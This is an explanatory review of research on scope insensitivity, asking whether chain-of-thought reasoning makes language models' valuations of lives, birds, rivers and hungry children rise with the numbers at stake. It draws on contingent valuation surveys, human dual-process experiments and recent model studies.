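# Does explicit reasoning make language models' moral judgments more sensitive to numbers?

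## What sensitivity to numbers means and how it is measured

Scope insensitivity, sometimes called "magnitude neglect" or "quantity neglect", is the tendency to value a large benefit hardly more than a small one of the same kind. The usual example is from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a survey that asked three groups of Americans how much their households would pay each year to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the scheme would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

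Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and their moral judgments can respond as little to numbers as people's do. Many models can now write out pages of reasoning before they answer. A common view is that people neglect numbers when they answer from quick feeling, and that slow thought corrects this, which suggests that reasoning would make models more sensitive to numbers too. Testing this takes care because "sensitive to numbers" can mean several things, and the usual tests measure only some of them.

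### The bird study and its critics

Economists put a price on things that aren't sold in any market by asking people what they would pay for them, a survey method called contingent valuation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected such surveys to be used in the claims against it, and it paid for the bird study. Desvousges and colleagues collected 1,205 questionnaires in two shopping malls near Atlanta. Each person saw only one of the three numbers, and after screening, each group had between 281 and 288 people. The median offer was $25 in every group. Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In 1993 an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration made this kind of comparison, called a "scope test", a requirement for surveys that value nature apart from its use.

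*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) raises several objections to the bird survey. Shoppers filled in the forms by themselves, and many of the shoppers were young. The forms also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a reader who went by the percentages could have seen three small shares and missed the hundredfold difference. A few enormous offers also distort the averages. After trimming the extremes, Carson finds a statistically significant increase of about $8.50 for each additional per cent of the bird population. He concedes that even the trimmed offers do not rise steadily, and that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick mall survey should count this one as a case of scope insensitivity.

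The groups were also small for answers that varied so much. Desvousges and colleagues estimated that their samples would have had to at least double for the differences in their main statistical model to become significant. Schkade and Payne later gave the same questionnaire to about 29 people per group, who spoke their thoughts aloud as they answered. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson dropped the two largest offers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds. Neither study varied how much people deliberated.

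### Elasticity

Whether the offers rise is one matter, and how fast they rise is another. Elasticity measures how fast: it is the percentage change in a valuation for a one per cent change in the number at stake. For two valuations V₁ and V₂ of two numbers N₁ and N₂,

elasticity = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(N₂ / N₁).

With more than two points, the elasticity is the slope of the straight line that best fits ln(valuation) against ln(number). An elasticity of 1 means that value grows in proportion to the number, and 0 means complete scope insensitivity. For the bird study, the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(100) = 0.095 / 4.605, or about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds raises the offer by 1.4 per cent.

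The same calculation works for the other data that Carson reprints. The last row of the table comes from a survey by Diamond and colleagues about protecting wilderness. One group valued a single area, and another valued all 57 areas, which have about ten times as much land.

| Data | Offers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bird study, averages | $80, $78, $88 | 0.02 |
| Bird study, medians | $25, $25, $25 | 0 |
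| Think-aloud version, averages | $84, $62, $122 | 0.08 |
| Think-aloud version, without the two largest offers | $54, $62, $88 | 0.11 |
| Think-aloud version, medians | $25, $30, $50 | 0.15 |
| One wilderness area against all 57 | $29, $79 | 0.44 |

The wilderness result is highly significant (p < 0.001), but its elasticity is below 0.5. Survey responses can therefore show statistically significant sensitivity to numbers and still be far from proportional to them.

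The 1993 panel listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that make a survey unreliable. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) takes up the long dispute over what "inadequate" means. Carson holds that economic theory determines the direction in which answers should change, but not by how much. Some critics of the surveys want an adding-up test, in which the amount people would pay for the whole must equal what they would pay for one part plus what they would pay for the rest if they already had that part. *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2016), by the economist John Whitehead, proposes elasticity as a more practical measure. Elasticity can also be used for language models without change.

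### Three standards

Write v(N) for the value that a person or a model places on saving N lives. A judgment might meet any of these standards:

- Order: more lives count for more. v(N) rises with N, by however little.
- Diminishing value: more lives count for more, and each further life adds less than the one before. The power curve v(N) = N^b, with b between 0 and 1, has this shape, and b is then the elasticity. If b is 0.5, four times as many lives count for twice as much. A logarithmic curve, on which every doubling adds the same amount, is another example.
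- Proportionality: v(N) is N times v(1), so the elasticity is 1.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that if all lives have equal value, the value placed on saving them should grow in proportion to their number, but that people respond more as if each additional life adds less value. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2023; first published in 2007) compares this pattern to the senses, where perceived brightness, for instance, grows more slowly than the light itself.

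Suppose a model has to choose between saving 2,000 people and saving 200,000, and picks the larger group every time. This shows that the model values saving the larger group more, but not how much more. A model that values lives in proportion to their number would make the same choice as one that values 200,000 lives only 2 per cent more than 2,000.

Sensitivity to numbers is a little easier to measure when saving some people means sacrificing others. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, from 1:10 to 10:1. Given the dilemmas as text, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best. With images, many models' choices depended less on the ratio. The experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning. Its text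 result shows that the numbers affect the choice, but the probabilities also depend on any reluctance to sacrifice people, so one cannot infer v(N) from them.

Gambles are a better way to measure how value grows with the number of people saved. Suppose a chooser can either save 100 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 250 people or nobody. If value is proportional to the number saved, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 250 = 125, which beats the certain 100. If value follows the square root, the certain rescue is worth 10 and the gamble only about 7.9. An experimenter can adjust the 250 until the chooser is indifferent, which happens at 200 under proportional value and at 400 under the square root. However, a chooser who simply dislikes risk will also hold out for more than 200, so risk aversion can be mistaken for discounting large numbers.

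The alternative is to ask people to trade lives against another good whose value is fixed, such as money from a large fund. Slovic describes an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people said how many lives a medical institute must save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 lives when 290,000 were, which implies roughly $1,100 per life in the small population and $100 in the large one. If value were proportional to the number of lives saved, the size of the population would make no difference, so people presumably considered the share saved as well as the number. Asking them to choose between saving a larger and a smaller group would not have revealed this.

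### When a flat answer is a mistake

Willingness to pay is a poor window on value once the sums become large. Somebody who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 a year for 200,000 to be proportional, and few households have that to spare. Even the $80 may be all that a family sets aside for good causes of this sort. Respondents may also doubt that the bigger scheme would work, in which case they are pricing a less likely benefit. None of these people need be confused about birds. (The budget excuse is weaker for a model that advises a government on how to spend somebody else's billions.)

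A capped answer scale produces the same flatness. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. In separate evaluation, where each sum had its own prompt, the ratings of nine chat models followed power curves with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at about three quarters of the maximum on average, and gains of £6 or more at almost the maximum, which left very little room on the scale for larger gains. Two of the models also did a joint evaluation, with all the sums in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Part of that increase may come from the change of format, since the models now returned a list. When the models rated one sum at a time with their earlier ratings in view, the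 average exponents reached only 0.34 to 0.56.

The same models also chose between gambles and certain sums. Gemini 3 Flash and four others took the gamble on more than 94 per cent of the trials where it had the higher expected value. So a model can rate £12 barely above £2 and still choose sensibly between them. An experimenter who had only the separate ratings would have concluded that the models were severely insensitive to scope. Marks and Vollberg varied the amounts and the context of the question, but they did not vary the amount of reasoning or ask about lives.

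A more radical defence of flat answers is that different people's losses do not add up at all. In his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?", the philosopher John Taurek imagines a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He reasons that nobody suffers all five deaths. Each of the five stands to lose only their own life, and the one person stands to lose just as much.

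The main reply to Taurek, which Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed, starts with one person on each side. Their claims balance, so tossing a coin is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the rescuer decides as if the newcomer were absent, which seems to deny that her life matters as much as the others. Michael Otsuka has objected that the newcomer can break the tie only if we have already added her claim to her neighbour's, which Taurek refuses to do. Most people will probably side with Kamm and Scanlon, but their argument only supports ranking larger groups above smaller ones. It doesn't establish whether a thousand lives are worth a thousand times as much as one.

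Proportionality requires a further premise, that a life is worth the same however many others survive along with it. If each additional life is instead worth less, two separate rescues of 1,000 people are worth more than a single rescue of 2,000, which is awkward because the same people are alive at the end. Slovic also allows for an elasticity above 1, which would be reasonable when losses are so large that they destroy a community as well as its members.

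The clearest mistakes are answers that conflict with the same judge's other answers, because we can identify them without settling which moral theory is right. Slovic reports an example from Kogut and Ritov, who asked people to contribute to the treatment of sick children. People who considered a single child gave more than people who considered a group of eight, although the total needed was the same. Yet when others had to choose between one of the children and the remaining seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. At least one of these patterns must be wrong by the standards of the people who produced them.

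### Numbing and the named victim

Studies often conflate scope insensitivity with psychic numbing. Scope insensitivity is a pattern in judgments, whatever its cause. Psychic numbing is a weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, and sometimes the total feeling weakens too. Numbing is one possible cause of scope insensitivity, but budgets and capped scales can also cause it. Numbing can also occur without scope insensitivity, as when an official feels nothing extra for the second hundred thousand victims but still doubles the relief budget because there are twice as many people to help. The distinction matters for language models because their judgments can be measured, while a rating of how bad something "feels" is only more text and may have no feeling behind it.

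The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named, described victim than to a group described by statistics. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people could donate up to $5 of their earnings. They gave far more when they read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than when they read about millions of hungry people in several African countries. The two appeals differ in name, story and vividness as well as in the number of victims, so one cannot calculate an elasticity from them. A model that stops favouring Rokia after reasoning has become less partial to named victims, but it may still respond to three million hungry children as it would to three thousand.

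### What it means for a model to reason

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so whatever the model writes before its final answer can influence that answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. An ordinary model will produce one if the user gives it a step-by-step prompt, which is an instruction to work through the problem before answering.

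A reasoning-trained model writes a long chain of thought before answering, without being told to, because its developer has trained it to do so, usually by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, often in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct results. Little of this bears directly on what 200,000 lives are worth, so any effect on moral judgment may be largely a by-product.

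Some of these models can run in either a reasoning mode, where they write a chain of thought before answering, or a direct mode, where they answer at once. Comparing the two modes of the same model is the cleanest comparison, because everything else about the model stays the same. Comparing a reasoning-trained model with an older ordinary one mixes the effect of reasoning with the effects of size, data and other training. A step-by-step prompt keeps the model fixed but changes the wording of the question, and a prompt that says "consider how many people are affected" directly encourages the sensitivity being measured.

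The next questions are whether reasoning makes a model mention the numbers, whether it makes the answer vary with them, and whether the change lasts. Mentioning is the easiest to check, by reading the chains of thought and counting the mentions. But it is weak evidence of sensitivity, since a model can write that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000 and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

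For the answer itself, an experiment has to vary the number and the reasoning together. Let R be 1 in reasoning mode and 0 in direct mode, and fit

ln V = a + b ln N + c R + d (R × ln N).

The elasticity is b in direct mode and b + d in reasoning mode, so d measures how reasoning changes sensitivity to numbers. The term c measures a general rise or fall in valuations. Suppose that a model would spend $100 million to save 2,000 lives and $110 million to save 200,000 in direct mode, and $150 million and $165 million in reasoning mode. Reasoning raises both amounts by 50%, but the elasticity is 0.02 in both modes. A study that varies only the number estimates b, and one that varies only the reasoning, at a fixed number, cannot separate c from d.

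Agreement with people's moral judgments does not measure a model's sensitivity to numbers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without extended reasoning on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Extended reasoning brought the models' judgments closer to people's, with a larger relative benefit in smaller models. But people are often insensitive to numbers themselves, so a model's judgments could move closer to theirs while its elasticity rose, fell or stayed the same.

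To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to test the same model again in direct mode, or during a task where nobody has asked it to weigh lives. A model might show an elasticity of 0.9 when it reasons and 0.1 when it answers immediately. If it makes most of its decisions without reasoning first, the 0.1 better describes what it will do.

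## What deliberation does to human judgments about numbers of victims

The idea that reasoning should reduce scope insensitivity comes from dual-process theory, which attributes judgment to a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one, often called System 1 and System 2. System 1 forms impressions automatically from feelings and images. System 2 uses words, rules and arithmetic, takes effort, and is partly a check on System 1. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick suggest that this checking is usually lax, so people base many decisions on first impressions they haven't examined.

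Slovic applies the theory to mass loss of life. In his account, System 1 evolved to deal with immediate, visible dangers to a small group, and it responds poorly to large-scale atrocities. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". People can do that multiplication with System 2, and Slovic thinks that those who reason this way would probably endorse the view that every life has equal value. This seems to imply that people who stop to think will give answers more nearly proportional to the number of victims.

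That inference has a gap, because deliberation could have either of two effects. It might replace the feeling with a calculation, so valuations start to grow with the number of victims. Or it might only weaken the feeling, so people value every rescue less and the number still makes no difference. In the equation ln V = a + b ln N + c R + d (R × ln N), R now stands for whether a person deliberates. If deliberation replaces the feeling, d is positive, but if it only weakens the feeling, c is negative and d is about zero.

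### Pandas by feeling and by calculation

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) provides the best evidence that calculation can replace feeling. It varied both the number at stake and the way people valued it. In one experiment, people considered donating to save either one panda or four. Some saw a cute picture of each panda, which encourages an emotional response, while others saw only a dot for each, which gave them little to consider except the number.

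People who relied on feeling distinguished between no pandas and some, but were largely insensitive to any further increase. Hsee and Rottenstreich describe their valuations as nearly a step function, and a perfect step has an elasticity of 0 between one panda and four. People who relied on calculation were more steadily sensitive across the range, but their valuations still fell some way short of proportionality, which would be an elasticity of 1. If somebody offered twice as much for four pandas as for one, the elasticity would be ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

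This result is weak evidence that reasoning would make language models more sensitive to numbers, because replacing a picture of a panda with a dot removes what people were reacting to and doesn't make them think for longer. Four pandas is also a number that people can picture, unlike 200,000 victims.

Hsee and Rottenstreich also developed a priming task that tries to change people's frame of mind without changing the stimulus. Before the main question, people either solve arithmetic problems or report their feelings. Other researchers later used the task in a study of real donations, where calculation helped much less.

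### Gifts to one child and to millions

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four studies in public places around a university in Pennsylvania. Participants filled in a survey about technology, received five one-dollar bills for it, and then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter was the appeal for Rokia, with her picture, and the other gave the statistics about hunger in Africa. Participants sealed their gifts in an envelope.

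In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. The lesson contrasted "Baby Jessica", a child who fell down a well in Texas and attracted more than $700,000 in donations, with the thousands of children who die in car accidents. Study 3, with 159 people, had no lesson, and one group received the girl's story and the statistics together. Study 4, with 165 people, used the priming task. One group worked out problems such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute, and the other answered questions such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

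| Study and condition | Average gift after reading about the girl | Average gift after reading statistics only |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1, lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 3, one kind of appeal | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Study 3, girl and statistics together | $1.43 | – |
| Study 4, feeling questions | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Study 4, arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Gifts to the girl were about half as large after either the lesson or the arithmetic. Gifts to the statistical victims differed by nine cents in both studies, which was not significant. So people treated the two appeals more consistently, but only because they gave less to the girl. Small and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people feel little sympathy for statistical victims, so deliberation can hardly reduce it, and that deliberation doesn't create any.

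The lesson said that people give "more" to specific victims, which some participants may have heard as "too much". Study 2 tested this on 99 people by telling half of them instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the average gift in all four groups was between $1.00 and $1.43. Perhaps the statistics in Study 3 simply made a small gift seem too small to matter. Study 4 therefore used arithmetic about moving objects, which shouldn't have that effect.

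These studies varied the kind of thinking but not the number of victims within one kind of appeal. The results fit the idea that deliberation weakens feeling without replacing it, but they can't establish that d is zero.

Some of the details are also open to doubt. Study 1 had only about 30 people per group and Study 4 about 40. Study 4 had no neutral group, so it can't show on its own whether the arithmetic lowered gifts or the feeling questions raised them. The untreated groups in Studies 1 and 3 gave the girl $2.83 and $2.38, which makes it more likely that the arithmetic lowered them. Small and colleagues also report the same F statistic, 3.49, for two different tests in Study 4, with p = .063 for the overall effect of the prime and p < .01 for its effect on gifts to the girl, which cannot both be right. In Study 1, participants' ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt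 did not differ significantly between the groups, which is a bigger problem for an explanation based on sympathy. However, these ratings predicted gifts best among people who saw the girl without the lesson, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups.

### A replication that found no effect

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated this work in a preregistered study, with their hypotheses and analyses set in advance. They found no identifiable victim effect. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in gifts that the kind of victim explains after accounting for other factors, was .000, with a 95% confidence interval that ended at .003. In the original Study 1 it was .06. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in the atlas of replications by the open-science group FORRT, lists theirs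 as the only replication attempt and records it as failed.

The replication used hypothetical donations, as Raiyan (2026) notes in *Narrative over Numbers*, a study of the same effect in language models. People may be more even-handed when they aren't giving away real money, so the replication doesn't show whether the effect exists for real donations.

Other studies, however, give some reason to think the identifiable victim effect is small or absent. According to Raiyan, a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects and found a Cohen's d of only about 0.10 for a single identified victim, and practically nothing for identified groups. In a signed peer review of another paper, Feldman says he and his colleagues reanalysed that meta-analysis and found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Correcting for it left a correlation of .002.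 He also lists three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 participants in total, in which identifying the victim had no main effect. Another preregistered experiment, with 2,003 Americans, closely followed one of Kogut and Ritov's and found that people were no more willing to contribute when a single victim was identified than when the victim was unidentified.

This changes what we can learn from Small and colleagues. If people give the same amount to one child as to millions before they deliberate, there is no gap for deliberation to close, and a study of that gap can't show what deliberation does. It would be a mistake to treat the drop in gifts to the girl as a settled fact about people and grade language models by whether they reproduce it. Scope insensitivity doesn't depend on this, because the bird survey had no named birds.

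### Kill–save ratios under mental load

Dilemmas about sacrificing people let researchers vary the number of victims directly. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pushing a man in front of it would save them. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice the utilitarian answer and refusing it the deontological one. Joshua Greene's dual-process model attributes refusal to a quick emotional reaction against harming somebody, and acceptance to slower reasoning about harms and benefits. If the model is right, people should accept the sacrifice less often when they are distracted.

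The most relevant human study on lives is Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, because it varied both the number of people saved per person killed and the opportunity to deliberate. In the first experiment, people judged dilemmas with different ratios under high or low mental load. In two more, people answered at their own pace or under time pressure. Trémolière and Bonnefon conclude that utilitarian answers stop requiring effort once the ratio is efficient enough, for example when killing one person saves 500. Under Greene's model, effort should matter in cases like the usual dilemma, where killing one person saves five.

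Deliberation could make people less sensitive to the number of people saved, as measured by how much a larger number raises acceptance of killing one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of undistracted people would kill one to save five, and 80 per cent would kill one to save 500. Suppose also that distracting people lowers the 70 per cent to 50 and leaves the 80 per cent unchanged. The larger number then raises acceptance by 30 percentage points among distracted people, but by only 10 among undistracted people.

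Most of the careful thinkers in the example already think that five lives justify the sacrifice, and a yes-or-no question gives them no way to say that 500 lives justify it much more strongly. Their answers therefore don't show that they have become worse at valuing lives. When a language model's choices depend less on the number after reasoning, the cause could be equally harmless. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model also accepted the sacrifice at the small number.

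It is uncertain whether cognitive load affects these judgments at all. Greene's own experiment had 82 participants. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the dual-process account, describes how each dilemma appeared letter by letter while digits scrolled past underneath, and people under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Greene's team had predicted that load would make utilitarian answers slower, less common, or both. Under load, these answers were about 0.75 seconds slower but no less common.

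Later results are mixed. Tinghög and colleagues tested time pressure and mental load in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) and did not find that either made utilitarian answers less common. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), high load made utilitarian choices more common in dilemmas that called for action and made no difference in those that called for inaction.

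*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 effects from experiments with 14,003 participants. The experiments put people under mental load, tired their self-control beforehand, prompted them to think in a particular way, or limited their time. The average effect was in the direction that Greene's model predicts but was not statistically significant. It was still not significant when Rehren kept only the personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, that many consider the best test.

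Trémolière and Bonnefon's finding could explain part of this, since averaging over different ratios would dilute an effect that exists only at modest ones. The drop under load at modest ratios may also be unreliable, in which case there would be no real effect for an efficient ratio to remove. Or counting digits for a few minutes may barely change how much people reflect. The evidence from differences between people is more favourable to Greene. Patil and colleagues (2021) found across eight studies that better and more reflective reasoners preferred utilitarian solutions. But such people differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show what would happen if the same person thought for longer.

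### First answers and second thoughts

*The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) used a two-response design to test how deliberation changes a person's moral judgment. Each participant read a dilemma and answered quickly while carrying a mental load, then saw the same dilemma again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. A participant could give a utilitarian answer both times, give a deontological answer both times, or switch in either direction. Comparing a group under pressure with a separate group given time to think would not show what any individual in the second group would have said without that time.

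Greene's model in its simplest form implies that most people who end up giving a utilitarian answer first gave a different one, because deliberation has to overrule the first emotional reaction. In four studies, Bago and De Neys found that more than 70 per cent of the final utilitarian answers were utilitarian from the start. If 80 people out of 100 ended up accepting the sacrifice, at least 56 of them had already accepted it while hurried and distracted. Deliberation might explain the answers of the other two dozen or so, but it isn't the source of most concern for the greater number.

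Even people who refuse the sacrifice seem to notice its consequences quickly. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found that people who gave deontological answers were less confident in them when the sacrifice would have served the greater good than when it would not, even under cognitive load. People who refuse quickly may therefore still have taken in the numbers, and their confidence may reveal a sensitivity that their choices do not show.

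De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concludes from findings like these that dual-process theorists were wrong to assign one kind of answer exclusively to deliberation. He thinks people can have competing intuitions of different strengths, including utilitarian ones. A reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), grants that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but still defends the existence of two processes, one emotional and one rational, mainly on evidence from patients with brain lesions. If both papers are right, how long someone takes to answer is a poor guide to which process produced the answer, so there is much less reason to expect that more time alone would restore attention to numbers.

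### What carries over to a language model

Raiyan treats a step-by-step prompt as a counterpart of System 2, and researchers have given models versions of the priming and teaching tasks. Based on the human evidence, we should expect reasoning to raise a model's elasticity only modestly and unreliably. The panda experiment supports a rise, but the donation studies provide weak evidence that deliberation lowers giving in general, and the two-response studies suggest that much of the concern for numbers may already be present in the immediate answer.

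The direction of any change probably depends on which considerations the reasoning brings up. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) ran perhaps the closest human equivalent of a step-by-step prompt in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. According to its title, thinking about reasons made people respond more to moral rules, which often count against sacrificing one person to save many. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and others on subsidising drugs for people with AIDS. Under mental load, both liberals and conservatives favoured patients who were not to blame for their infection. Given the chance to think, liberals helped both kinds of patient equally, while conservatives did not. The effect of deliberation depended on the values people already held. Similarly, if a model has a strong rule against causing harm, its reasoning may lead to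 that rule without taking the number of victims into account.

The analogy between human deliberation and a model's chain of thought has weaknesses. Dual-process theorists usually mean two different kinds of processing that can produce conflicting judgments, whereas a model's chain of thought comes from the same network that would have written the immediate answer. If training on charity appeals has made that network favour a vividly described child, the chain of thought can have the same bias. The extra text does give the model a place to keep intermediate results. For example, it can write down that one scheme saves a hundred times as many people as another and use that in later steps. Reasoning should therefore help most when the difficulty is arithmetic, and there is less reason to expect it to help when the difficulty is deciding how much the people matter.

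A model's immediate answer is also a poor match for a hurried person's. A person who is watching for fives may not have read the dilemma properly, whereas a model in direct mode has processed every word of it, with no second task and no time limit. The model does have less computation available before it answers, but this is different from being distracted. Much of its training text was written by people who took their time, including philosophers and the economists who write cost–benefit reports, so its immediate answers can reflect their deliberation.

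Small and colleagues argue that people gave the girl less because analytical thinking reduced their sympathy. A language model may have no sympathy to reduce, so if it donates less to a named child after reasoning, the cause could be something else, such as a learned association between analytical prose and small sums.

The two-response design transfers to language models better than the theory does, because an experimenter can start the same model afresh as often as needed, with or without explicit reasoning and with any number of victims. A human participant cannot forget the first answer before giving the second. However, if the experimenter asks for both answers in one conversation, the model reads its quick answer before it reasons, and its chain of thought may end up justifying that answer.

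## Spending and donation tests in which the number affected varies

The bird survey is easy to adapt for language models. An experimenter asks a model how much to spend on a problem, then asks again in a new conversation, changing only the size of the problem. One person ran an informal version of this test on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and posted the results on a forum.

### A company's problem and GPT-3.5

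The prompt described a company with a problem that affects X per cent of its staff and makes each of them lose the equivalent of one working day a week. The model had to suggest a reasonable percentage of revenue to spend on solving it, giving only a numerical range as a quick "gut" reaction. The experimenter avoided asking what the model itself would pay, because that would assume it had preferences.

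GPT-3.5 suggested the same range for every X above 25. It also gave almost the same answers when the affected employees could not work at all. It therefore suggested about the same spending for a company where nobody can work as for one where a quarter of the staff lose one day in five, although the first company loses twenty times as much labour.

The experimenter varied the instructions about reasoning as well as the size of the problem. Dropping the request for a gut reaction changed the answers but left them flat across problem sizes. When the model had to write out its reasoning before giving a range, its answers became more erratic and still did not grow in proportion to the size of the problem. The reasoning was often flawed, and the range did not always follow from it. The answers stopped being flat only when the experimenter asked about all the sizes in one conversation.

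The experimenter had expected reasoning to help, and trusted this result the least. They had done the work quickly in a spreadsheet, warned that it might contain errors, and wanted to see it repeated properly with newer models. The model could also have taken "reasonable" spending to mean what such a problem usually costs to fix, and some fixes, such as new software, cost much the same however many people use them. In the single conversation, the experimenter started with the smallest X and worked up, so the model could have raised each answer simply because the number in the question had gone up.

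### Clean rivers and newer models

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and nobody seems to have run a full follow-up to this test with current models, several problem sizes, and reasoning switched on and off. The closest equivalent is *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), which gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost it a stated tax every year for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and a model's valuation is roughly the tax at which it recommends a yes vote half the time. The policy covered the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or a region about 25 times larger that includes the household's own watershed.

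Because the model acts as an adviser, the test has a clear standard: recommending a lower payment for a policy that delivers strictly more is a mistake, even though people may undervalue a larger scheme because it is hard to think about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made this mistake in five of eight comparisons between the region and the home watershed. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, voted yes at almost any price, so Alexander and Kling could not recover most of their valuations. The two newest models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

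To pass, a model only had to value the region at least as much as the home watershed. The table shows how little more the newest models would pay for the region than for the home watershed. The models' valuations, for a household with an income of $75,000, are estimates from curves that Alexander and Kling fitted to the votes. The table also gives people's average valuations from the original survey. Level 1 is water in its natural state, and higher levels are worse. The elasticities, in brackets, assume that the region is exactly 25 times larger.

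| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5, home → region | GPT-5.6 Terra, home → region | People, home → region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $1,155 → $1,463 (0.07) | $1,623 → $2,066 (0.07) | $316 → $300 (−0.02) |
| No area is worse than Level 2 | $1,808 → $1,753 (−0.01) | Both above the $3,000 limit | $492 → $463 (−0.02) |
| No area is worse than Level 3 | $1,220 → $1,058 (−0.04) | $1,184 → $1,747 (0.12) | $217 → $207 (−0.01) |

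Sonnet 5's two falls are not statistically significant, but none of the elasticities is above 0.12. Sonnet 5 would pay $1,155 for the home watershed and $462 to improve a single distant one by one level, a total of $1,617. It would pay only $1,463 for the whole region, so the rest of the region apparently adds nothing. A household has good reason to care most about its own river, but that doesn't explain why the whole region is worth less than two of its parts. The household's budget doesn't explain it either, since Sonnet 5 would pay $1,808 for a different improvement at home. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income discounted for distance. Such a rule would produce figures much like these.

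The models were free to reason before every vote, so the table can't show how reasoning affected their votes. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked older models to name the highest acceptable tax, either as a bare figure or after reasoning. Reasoning raised valuations generally, multiplying Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Alexander and Kling do not report whether it also raised the region's value relative to the home watershed's, which would show greater sensitivity to the size of the area.

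*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with reasoning on and off in a game where they drive tractors and can use fuel to swerve around an animal. The models ran over many more animals with reasoning off. The amount of fuel needed to swerve varied, but each decision concerned a single animal, so the game can't show whether a model would use more fuel to spare ten animals than to spare one.

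### From one victim to three million

Experiment 7 of Raiyan's study of charitable giving has the widest range of victim numbers. Sixteen models read that they had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The appeal described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing severe hunger. Half of the prompts gave only the number, and the other half added context, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million.

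The elasticity between those two points is ln(2.38 / 3.29) / ln(3,000,000), or about −0.02. The total falls as the number of lives rises, so on average the models don't meet even the weakest standard, that more lives should count for more. Raiyan presents this as the diminishing sensitivity that people show, but with diminishing sensitivity the total would still rise. The pattern looks more like the severe form of psychic numbing, in which the total feeling weakens too.

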